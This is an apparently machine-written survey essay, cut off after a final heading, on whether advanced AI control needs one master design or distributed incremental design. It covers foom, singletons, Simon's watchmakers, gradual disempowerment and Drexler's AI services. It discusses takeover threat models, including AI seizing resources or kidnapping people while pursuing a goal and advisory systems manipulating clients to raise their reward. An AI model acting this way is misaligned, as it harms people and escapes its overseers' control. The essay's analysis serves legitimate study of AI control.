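# Whether advanced AI needs one central control design or can be governed by distributed, incremental design

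## What "central control" and "distributed design" mean here

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping it doing what the people responsible for it want. Developers now do this mostly by testing a system, releasing it and patching what goes wrong. Writers disagree about whether this approach can work for systems as capable as humans, or far more capable. Some hold that such systems will be safe only under a master design, a single control design that is settled in advance and that every advanced system runs under. Others reply that people have almost never built complex technology that way. In their view, many parties each designed a part, saw it fail and repaired it, and AI can be developed the same way. A middle view is that everyone must obey a few common rules but can design the rest freely.

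### Who designs, and when

"Centralised" is ambiguous in these arguments because it covers two separate questions. One is whether a single body or many bodies design the controls. The other is whether they design them all at once, before the systems run, or step by step as faults come to light. The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
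| **One body designs** | A master design, complete before launch | An aviation regulator that learns from accidents |
| **Many parties design** | A constitution or protocol, settled once and then used by many | Markets; common law |

In the clearest case of master design, a single AI project would specify the goals and limits of a very powerful machine before switching it on. Nobody has done this, but the other three combinations have long histories.

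Civil aviation has a central designer that works incrementally. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules. When an airliner crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and recommends changes, and the FAA decides which of them to make binding. Nobody could have written today's rulebook in 1930, because much of it responds to crashes that happened later.

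Many parties can also settle a framework all at once. Delegates from twelve American states drafted a constitution in the summer of 1787, and legislatures, courts and citizens have worked within it ever since. The Internet Protocol, the common format for addressing and forwarding packets of data, is a technical example. The version that engineers published in 1981 is still in wide use, and network operators have built around it without asking them. This category fits the table least neatly, because a handful of engineers wrote the protocol itself, though it left nearly everything else for many others to design.

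Markets and common law have no single designer or founding moment. A seller whose product hurts people loses customers or lawsuits and changes the product. A judge decides one dispute, and later judges follow the ruling, narrow it or abandon it.

People often offer evidence on one of the two questions as if it settled the other. Aviation's safety record is evidence for learning from accidents, but not for doing without a central authority, since aviation has one. Likewise, if rival AI developers would race each other into carelessness, that is a reason to have a common authority, but not a reason to think the authority must get its design right at the first attempt. Real cases can also fall between the categories. Americans have amended their constitution twenty-seven times, so even "settled once" is a matter of degree.

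### Alignment, agents and general intelligence

Alignment controls an AI system from the inside, through its goals, whereas permissions, monitoring and off switches control it from outside. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines alignment for superintelligent AI as the set of technical problems in robustly directing such systems at intended objectives. Superintelligent here means substantially surpassing humans in all capacities. Outer alignment is the problem of picking the right goal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a particular goal into the system at all, even an imperfect one. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty because training works on behaviour that developers can observe, and developers have no way to verify that a system has a given inner property.

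An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out its own actions. It does not need desires or feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever the opponent does and changes its plan when an obstacle appears. A program that translates a page on request and then stops is not an agent in this sense, even if it translates well.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", in the words of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes giving AI systems the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people and combining the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 is AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*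 (2026) rejects both definitions, partly on the ground that human cognition is not itself general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

The choice of definition matters in practice because anyone who wants a control design ready before AGI arrives has to know what would count as arrival. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues described current systems as narrower than educated people overall but far better than them at some tasks. A system that uneven could be dangerous in one field well before its total score came near 100, and a deadline tied to the total would be too late for that field.

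### Three levels at which control can be unified

A demand for "one" control design can also mean different things. Within a single AI system, it means that one set of goals or one controlling part directs everything the system does, rather than several parts that check or outvote each other. Across systems, it means common technical rules, such as the same permissions, record-keeping and means of shutdown, whoever built the system. Across institutions, it means that one body has final authority.

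The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for unity at the institutional level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

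Bostrom's definition allows many kinds of agency. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. It could also be a moral code, which would have no headquarters, provided that people everywhere adopt it, enforce it on each other and use it to coordinate their actions. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does.

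A system can be centralised at some levels and distributed at others, as an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows. In a November 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a galactic operating system whose root account, the login with permission to change anything, is controlled by an 80 per cent majority vote of the populace. He suggested that "uploads", human minds copied into computers, might set up something of this kind. Everyone in such a world follows the same technical rules because everyone runs on one operating system. Authority is also unified, by Bostrom's definition, although the whole population shares it. The minds themselves have no common design or aims, since each upload is still the person it was.

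AI systems could also share one control design without being under a single authority. Two rival governments could install copies of the same design in their AI systems and still go to war, since nobody would hold authority over both. An argument for a singleton therefore does not by itself support a master design, and an objection to world government is not an objection to having all AI systems follow the same technical rules.

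### How the dispute began

Bostrom first published informal remarks about singletons in 2002. In the 2005 note he hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, which he thought "more likely true than not". The plausible routes he named include a breakthrough in AI that gives a single agency a decisive lead.

That route draws on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a term that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. AI helps to build better AI, which is better at building the next system, so ability grows rapidly. This growth could in principle spread across the whole economy. "Foom" is the name for the local version, in which one project outruns the rest of the world. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument as a single computer going "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky's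 own statement included a threshold above which an AI's attempts to improve itself lead to runaway growth in ability, and below which they achieve little.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the audience in the thousands. Hanson framed the question with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps nearly all the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

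A few days later, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the others. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if earlier wins help to produce later ones. It shrinks if information leaks between competitors, if they share standards, or if they need inputs from each other. After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added others, including one he said was among those he paid most attention to, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The two men largely agreed about which factors mattered but disagreed about their combined effect for AI.

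Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed less about singletons than their tone suggests. At the end of November Yudkowsky wrote that a future without one looked "obviously abhorrent" to him, but he then allowed that certain stable global properties might do instead. Hanson answered that it was not obvious people should refuse a singleton if they could choose the kind. He worried about the war that somebody might have to fight to create it.

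The Astral Codex Ten essay's description of the disagreement as one between gradual and sudden change is fair but incomplete, because Hanson also expected fast growth. His *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017) repeats an estimate that an economy run by AI might double every month, but he doubted that one project could keep that growth to itself.

In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated privately at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky, who spoke for the motion, led 45 to 40 in the vote before the debate, and Hanson led 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson, who reported the figures in *Debating Yudkowsky*, thought the result probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. He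 thought the main disagreement was about the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. If a few of them are very powerful, the team that finds one might use it to find the next before anyone catches up, but no team gets that far ahead if useful insights are mostly small and numerous.

The debate about AI growth became a debate about design because foom would settle both how many designers matter and whether they can learn as they go. If one project outruns the world, only its controls matter, and its builders have to get them right before the rapid growth begins. Without foom, the two questions are separate. There may be one designer or many, and either way there may be time to learn. MIRI published the collected debate in 2013. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined at length what would follow if a single project did get far ahead. Hanson's 2017 essay considered the case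 in which no project does, and predicted that people would invent most of their controls after seeing how real systems behave.

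## The case for many local fixes made over time

The case for distributed, incremental design rests on the claim that complex systems that work have grown out of simpler ones that already worked. If that is right, nobody can expect to write a complete control design for advanced AI before there is an advanced AI to try it on. Theorists, engineers and economists have each argued for some version of this claim, but their arguments lead to different conclusions about who should do the designing.

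### Simon's two watchmakers

The best-known argument is a parable from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start over. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the subassembly in his hand, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

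Simon, an economist who was also one of the founders of AI research, put numbers on the difference. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he places 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row, and he succeeds nine times out of ten. To compare them, Simon multiplied three ratios:

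- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) and Tempus only one, which gives 1/111.
- A phone call costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, which gives 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly that he completes.

The product is about 3,600. Simon rounded it to 4,000, so on his estimate Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

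An exact calculation gives about half that. Let E(n) be the expected number of placements needed to get n parts together without a call, and p the chance of a call at each part. The watchmaker first has to get n − 1 parts together, then he tries one more, and with probability p he has to start again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n)

Starting from E(0) = 0, the solution is

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

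For Tempus, with n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, this comes to 2,316,257 placements. Hora needs 10.57 placements for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111, so Tempus needs 1,974 times as many. At ten seconds a placement, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs 268 days of nonstop work.

The discrepancy comes mainly from the figure of 5. Hora loses roughly 5 parts' work when the phone rings, but Simon's formula uses that figure for every attempt, even though nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use ten parts. The true average is about 9.6 placements per attempt. Without rounding, Simon's formula gives 3,775, and replacing 5 with 9.6 lowers the result to 1,974. The error doesn't weaken his argument. Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of building in stages.

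The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings, as the same formula shows.

| Chance of a call at each part | Tempus's placements | Hora's placements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 29,857 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,974 |

If no calls interrupt the work, Hora is the slower of the two, because he also has to handle his 110 subassemblies as parts. Building everything in one go is faster when nothing goes wrong halfway, but it is hopeless if something goes wrong even once in a hundred steps.

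Simon's watchmaker parable is an argument for stable intermediate stages, not for many designers, since Hora planned the whole watch, including where to divide it, before he picked up a part. (Simon was mainly interested in evolution, which has no planner. Stable molecules and cells last long enough to become the building blocks of something larger.) When a phone call interrupts Hora, he loses at most the piece he is working on. People who want a master design for AI have in mind the kind of accident that burns down the shop, and the model includes nothing like that.

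Simon's other example, about feedback, is a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Simon concluded that human problem solving and evolution both owe their speed to information about partial success. Incremental design of AI controls works only as well as the feedback developers get. They can repair a model that gives wrong answers because they see the wrong answers, but they have nothing to work from if a fault produces no sign until the system is powerful.

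### Parts that interact weakly

Repairing one part at a time also requires that a change to one part does not upset the others. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by their overall temperatures, not by those of individual cubicles.

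Simon puts the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles in a square table. The large rates all fall into blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room, and every rate outside the blocks is smaller than a small number ε. The smaller ε is, the longer an engineer can work on one room and ignore the rest of the building.

Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but a great many natural and social systems do. He explained this with the watchmaker argument, that nested systems are the ones that have had time to evolve. He also allowed for another explanation, that complex systems without the property may largely escape human observation and understanding. His own examples have exceptions. Most industries depend closely on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

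An economy with thousands of separate AI products, each built for one trade, would be nearly decomposable. It would be much less so if most of those products ran on the same few models, because a fault in one model would appear at once in every product that used it. A single model is also hard to divide. Training adjusts all the numbers in a neural network together to improve an overall score, so nobody assembles the network from parts with known boundaries, and correcting one behaviour can change others.

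### Where to divide, and how many designers

Caulfield warns in *Simon’s Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* that Hora would do little better than Tempus if he divided the watch into the wrong subassemblies. Building in stages can also leave permanent defects. Caulfield's example is the blind spot in human vision, which evolution cannot remove because no series of useful intermediate eyes leads from the human eye to one without a blind spot.

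In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed into the right subpieces". He was criticising colleagues who had split the problem into specialised pieces and hoped the pieces would one day fit together. Brooks proposed building simple but complete creatures, running them in the real world, and adding abilities one layer at a time, so that every stage produced a complete working system. His six-legged robot Genghis had a small processor for each leg and no central controller for walking, and its gait came from the legs reacting to each other.

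Brooks's argument counts against a master design, because designers who do not understand how intelligence divides into parts are badly placed to specify in advance how to control all of it. It counts equally against fixing the boundaries between modules now and leaving different parties to build the modules. Later research has weakened the case for his preferred route, which began with insect-level intelligence, because language models acquired broad abilities without going through a similar stage. His premise has held up better, since researchers can train such a model and still be unable to identify its working parts.

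John Gall, an American paediatrician who collected examples of failed systems, made the general claim most bluntly. In *General Systemantics* (1975) he wrote that working complex systems are "invariably found to have evolved from a simple system that worked". He added that a complex system designed from scratch never works and cannot be patched to make it work. Software engineers call this Gall's law. Its supporters contrast the World Wide Web, which began simply and grew, with CORBA, a standard for connecting programs on different computers that began with a complex specification.

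Gall's law is weak evidence. Gall worked from anecdotes, many of which he chose because something had failed, and a single counterexample would refute his "invariably" or "never". He also wrote, just before stating the law, that a simple system may or may not work. So starting small doesn't guarantee success, even if he was right that starting big always fails.

Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organisations inevitably produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim known as Conway's law. If two teams rarely talk, the parts they build will reflect that. The paper also supports incremental design. Conway thought that the first design is almost never the best possible one, so an organisation has to stay flexible enough to change its mind and rearrange its teams.

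Conway's view on the number of designers, though, supports the other side more. Among a hundred people, there are nearly 5,000 pairs who might need to talk. A manager who fears the blame for a late project assigns too many people to it and then has to restrict who talks to whom, so the system fragments as the organisation does. Conway expected two well-chosen people working for a year to produce a better system than a hundred people working for a week. His ideal is a few designers who make many revisions, which in the earlier table's terms is closer to one body designing step by step than to a market.

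### Hanson's outside view

Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017). Taking an outside view means guessing that a future event will resemble similar past events. Hanson compares advanced software with physical devices and social organisations, which people already have experience of controlling. He describes a world where software does nearly all the jobs, and people may work for fun but add little value.

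Hanson argues that most innovation comes from many small contributions, and that firms and cities are large because of economies of scale and networks, not single great inventions. He infers from Conway's law that the present division of work into jobs, firms, professions and nations could survive in such a world, because organisations need their familiar lines of communication more than software needs any particular structure. This inference is weaker than the law itself, because Conway was describing people, who can hold only so many conversations. Programs that exchange information easily might not reproduce the same boundaries.

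Hanson also distinguishes narrow tasks from wide ones. A human worker does a job and also thinks about how to do it better and what to do first, because one brain can do all of this. Software need not combine these tasks, so Hanson expects most programs to do narrow tasks, while separate and rather different programs handle "meta-tasks", such as deciding which tasks to do and how to group them. A narrow program may do its task badly, or an enemy may seize control of it. But except in the case of weapons, there is little extra danger in its doing the task very well, even if nobody understands how. The danger that most worries AI safety researchers, a highly effective system working towards the wrong goal, arises mainly in wide tasks such as investment, management, law and governance. People who deploy AI would know to concentrate their controls there.

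Hanson argues that failures would mostly be local. People who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors may lose money in a firm that lets AI make its main decisions. Because the people who rely on a system suffer when it goes wrong, they have good reason to find better controls. His example of citizens letting an AI tell the police whom to jail fits this pattern less well, because the people jailed may have had no say in adopting the system and cannot switch to another. They have reason to correct the fault but little power to do so. Hanson concedes that "local" failures will extend further as the world becomes more closely coordinated.

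The essay's central historical argument is about timing. People sometimes invent controls in the abstract or try them out on small test versions, but most improvements come after they have seen how real systems behave. Somebody who thought hard about how to restrain rulers a hundred thousand years ago, or about how to control complex firms a thousand years ago, would have achieved little, and it was not too late to start once rulers and firms existed. The main drawback of waiting is that design features become entrenched, though Hanson thinks that an important enough problem justifies the effort of changing them. His example of rulers suggests that waiting can still do great harm, because a great many people lived and died under unrestrained rulers before humanity learned how to restrain them.

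Hanson thinks people would have some tested controls for advanced AI, because they already use law, property rights, constitutions, chains of command and democracy to control organisations. He expects advanced software systems to control each other with variations on these mechanisms, which could also protect people. For example, a law that stops software from stealing from other software may also stop it from stealing from people. He warns, however, that a faster economy may have wars and revolutions more often, and that people who cannot keep up will need allies who can, including software.

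In an addendum to the essay, Hanson describes the loss he expects in terms of agency costs, which are what people lose when those who act for them do not fully serve their interests, as when a manager gives a comfortable job to a friend. Larger systems have proportionally larger agency costs. According to Hanson, however, these costs mostly take the form of waste and easy jobs, not a fortune that someone else accumulates. People pay more but still get what they want. Suppose that waste rose from a tenth of output to a third while output grew tenfold. People would still receive more than seven times as much as before. Hanson thinks the loss from imperfect control of AI would be similar, a growing cost on a much faster-growing income, and would be nothing like extinction.

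### What survives of the 2017 argument

Hanson made his case on the assumption that there would be no foom, that peaceful technologies would matter much more than those of war and theft, and that nobody would manage to copy human minds into computers. He also estimated that without such copies, AI of this kind was several centuries away. That estimate now looks badly wrong, given the evidence on the speed of AI progress.

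The error weakens his advice more than his argument. Hanson suggested that people worried about AI should save their money until they understood more, or else improve society's general institutions, for example through futarchy, his proposal to choose policies using betting markets. He thought there was little to learn so early about controlling AI. But developers can now observe capable systems, and by Hanson's own principle that is when work on control becomes worthwhile. The institutional improvements he recommended also become more urgent if there is less time to make them.

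Hanson's distinction between narrow and wide tasks and his account of agency costs do not depend on when advanced AI arrives, but his reliance on institutions partly does. He expected methods of control to improve about as fast as software, which is easier to believe over centuries than over a decade or two, because legislatures and courts adapt slowly.

The picture of narrow software has become less accurate for a different reason. Developers now sell one general model for thousands of narrow uses, so a narrow task no longer implies a narrow system. A model that answers customers' complaints may also be able to write malicious code. Hanson's advice to watch the wide tasks most closely is still sensible, but a controller who looked only at a system's intended use would miss what else it can do. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services concerns whether developers could go back to narrower systems.

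### Turbojets and bridges

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, defended incremental safety work by comparing AI to aviation. In a post on X in May 2024, he likened calls for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to a call in 1925 for urgent work on airliners that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that doing so afterwards took decades of careful engineering and refinement rather than a magic recipe.

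LeCun's comparison of AI to the turbojet is about timing as well as method. He doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence, so in his view nobody has invented the turbojet of AI yet. Someone who sees today's models as early versions of human-level AI would say we are closer to 1940, when jets were already flying and engineers could learn from them. Refinement worked for jets because even the worst crash killed hundreds of people rather than millions, and investigators could examine the wreckage while aviation carried on. The comparison is a fair guide to AI failures on that scale, but it can't show whether all AI failures will be on that scale, which is what LeCun and his opponents disagree about.

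In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that AI is like any other technology, in that people develop it incrementally, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He saw a contradiction in the idea of engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He also borrowed a remark from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that civil engineers just talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down.

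Russell himself is more worried, because he thinks the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective, becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. Pinker's contradiction also disappears if building a system takes different skills from inspecting it. Bridge builders can calculate the load on each beam, but developers can train a neural network without being able to read what it has learned, so their skill at training does not ensure that their tests are good.

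### Institutions that no longer need people

Hanson, LeCun and Pinker all rely on someone noticing that a system has failed. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without runaway AI self-improvement or a hostile machine, and perhaps without any single failure that anyone would think to repair.

They begin by observing that economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people to function. A state needs workers to tax, officials to run it and soldiers to defend it, and a government that ruins or enrages its population risks losing all of them. This dependence has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it helps keep these systems serving people.

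If AI takes over the work, the dependence weakens, and so do the open forms of control. A strike has little force when machines can do the job, and machines that police a crowd have no sympathy to stop them from firing. No one has to plan this outcome, because a firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI acts sensibly, and its competitors have to follow. Where incentives already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may also pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.

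People normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters use the state to restrain firms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because AI would weaken people's position in the economy, culture and government at about the same time, and whoever gained economic power could use it to shape the law and public opinion. They think the eventual loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, and so great that people could no longer secure even their basic needs.

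The nearest precedent they offer is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals and so needs less from its citizens. Such governments have often been less responsive to their populations. Norway is one exception. It was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they were in place before the oil money. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and there is no existing example of a state that needs nothing from its people.

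This objection targets the weakest point in Hanson's argument. He begins with a world in which people add little value, then relies on law, property and democracy to protect them. AI systems, or the people who own them, might well keep such institutions to deal with one another, but those institutions would not necessarily keep protecting everyone else. Property law in slave societies protected slaveholders from each other and did nothing for the slaves. Similarly, agency costs stay modest only while people can dismiss those who act for them.

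Several writers have replied to the objection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone will receive the returns from automated labour, so governments can redistribute them, perhaps mainly to people who lose their jobs. This reply addresses lost wages better than lost influence. It assumes that votes will still count as much when a government needs nothing else from its voters, which is the point in dispute. It works better as advice that people who want this kind of redistribution should secure it while governments and employers still need their labour.

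In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds for including the feedback that makes risks worse but not the feedback that would hold them back. These scenarios depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects the course of AI to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks severe social conflict could begin before the technology that people fear has arrived.

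This is a good reason to doubt a smooth and unopposed decline, but a weaker reason to expect that people would keep control, because the outcome of a conflict depends on what each side can withhold from the other. Strikers and mutinous soldiers have power when somebody needs them, so opposition would be most effective early, before AI had replaced many workers and soldiers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for disempowerment. Surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to restore it. By that test, an economy could run almost entirely on AI without disempowering anyone, because people can delegate decisions, as they often do, while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. But the paper accepts that many individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together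 weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument supports a master design less than it may appear to. A common control design that made every AI system obey its owner would not prevent the outcome they describe, because owners would still have reasons to replace workers, officials and soldiers with AI. Preventing it would take some authority over how society uses AI, which is a much larger demand.

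Incremental design relies on people repairing the faults they observe, but in this scenario every system may be working as its owner intended. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government. Such measurements could warn people of a problem they would otherwise miss, but the warning would help only if people acted while they still had enough influence to change course.

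## General intelligence as many services rather than one agent

AI can be repaired one piece at a time only if it is made of separate pieces. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even AI with abilities far beyond human ones can be built this way.

Drexler starts from the way people already use AI, through services such as translation programs that each perform a bounded task on request. A superhuman translator might have to know a great deal of history, chemistry and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Drexler then imagines services for more and more tasks, until they cover nearly everything people do. One of those tasks is building new services, so people could use the existing services to fill gaps in the collection. Together the services would be generally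 intelligent, even if no single one was. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" means roughly what "general" means in AGI.

### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler thinks AI can speed up its own development without the single self-improving machine of the foom scenario. If AI can eventually do every task that people do, it can do the tasks that make up AI research, and researchers can hand these over one at a time. By 2017 they had programs that searched for better neural network designs and training methods, although people still had to decide what the programs searched through. This process could still lead to an intelligence explosion, but it would improve a shared stock of methods and components, and no system would have to rewrite itself. The process can produce agents, among other products, but does not need an agent to drive it.

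Keeping development separate from use has practical advantages. A translation program doesn't need to include the tools for building translation programs. If its developers freeze it before release, they can test the same system that customers will use, which they can't do with a system that keeps changing itself. Learning is also cheaper when developers pool it. If N self-driving cars send their records to one developer, the developer collects a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time, and each car's share of the training cost is 1/N. A thousand cars gather as much experience in a day as one car does in almost three years.

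The cars also show that services can be distributed while their design stays central, because one company decides what all of the thousands of vehicles doing the driving learn. Drexler's argument is about how to divide the work of intelligence, and it leaves open how many parties design the divisions.

He also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer, because optimising for a bounded task removes whatever does not help with it. Components optimised this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is plausible for waste that developers measure, but optimisation would not remove a harmful tendency that used little computing time or helped a system score well on its tests.

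### A large task, from request to result

Drexler's main worked example is engineering design. A system that designs an electric ferry for a port authority, for example, has to model the world, make plans and talk to people. These abilities would also make a hostile agent dangerous.

The port's staff begin by describing the ferry in ordinary language, with sketches and examples of ferries they like. One service turns the conversation into a rough concept and asks about whatever is unclear. It can use a model that predicts what people approve of, so it might ask about wheelchair access before anyone at the port has thought of it. Another service turns the concept into a formal specification with a budget, a passenger capacity and safety limits. The staff correct the specification until it describes what they want, so people set the goal and limit the scope at this stage.

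Other services then generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. They store useful designs in a library for later projects. Separate services check the best designs for faults, compare them with rival proposals and send the port and its regulators a report on the risks. The staff pick a design, ask for changes or give up the project. Once the ferry is running, developers use records of its performance to improve the design system.

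No component in this chain has the job of getting a ferry built regardless of obstacles, or of improving itself. Drexler points out that human engineers already divide design work in much the same way. A single general agent would have to perform the same steps, but where people couldn't see them.

Drexler gives a similar answer to MIRI's example of a superintelligent machine that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. He says cancer research consists of many tasks, so nobody would sensibly give it to one machine as a single task. The law already requires people to approve some of these tasks, such as experiments on patients.

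All of this assumes that people can judge what the services show them, but a system that gives advice might learn to manipulate its clients. If V is the value of a plan when the client follows it, and p is the probability that the client does, then rewarding the system for the results of its advice means rewarding p × V. The system can then increase its reward by raising p, including through exaggeration. Drexler proposes rewarding V alone. For example, if a plan is worth 12 and the client is equally likely to accept or reject it, a system rewarded for results scores 6 on average. A misleading sales pitch that made acceptance certain would raise that to 12. Under Drexler's rule, the plan scores 12 with or without the pitch. He admits that commercial pressure can bring the problem back, since the advice that sells best may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate.

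### Whether one agent would do better

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo thinks many tasks do not divide well. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but he doubts that people can specify or even understand those parts without a heavy loss of performance, because nobody knows the best way to divide up thinking. Rodney Brooks made much the same complaint about robotics in 1991.

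Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar lesson from computer vision and language in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. In both fields, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build it.

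Drexler replied that general ability covers too many tasks for anyone to train it as a single task. A self-driving car trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could have learned about that from playgrounds. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because developers have since trained single language models on text from nearly every field, including text about roads and playgrounds.

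Services might also combine into an agent that nobody designed. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on how another carries it out, so the firm has no reason to keep her. Without her, the systems together make decisions and act on them, perhaps with the open-ended goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats.

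Drexler thinks people can avoid handing strategic decisions to AI, because they have little reason to give them up. Missile defence and fast trading may require machines to act without waiting for anyone, but long-term strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. This argument fits leaders who want to stay in charge, but it is less reassuring about owners who only want money. A manager who always takes the system's top option also has little control over the decision.

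Ngo also worried that the service coordinating the others would be very like an agent, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans to run a long and complicated project. He guessed that Drexler would break the coordinator into bounded services too, in which case the question is again whether divided systems can compete.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another critic, argued that a bounded planning service asked to cure cancer could still produce a plan that wiped out humanity. Shah answered that the danger would be in the plan, where people could look for it, and that this seemed easier to deal with than danger in the system's own aims. Dai was thinking of someone in a hurry who removes the human review and sends the plans straight to machines.

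Drexler hopes that people will have very capable services before anyone builds a dangerous general agent, and can use them to prepare defences. Dai also objected that anyone who had the services could start assembling an agent immediately. This is hard for Drexler to answer because he wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

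### Drexler's later judgement

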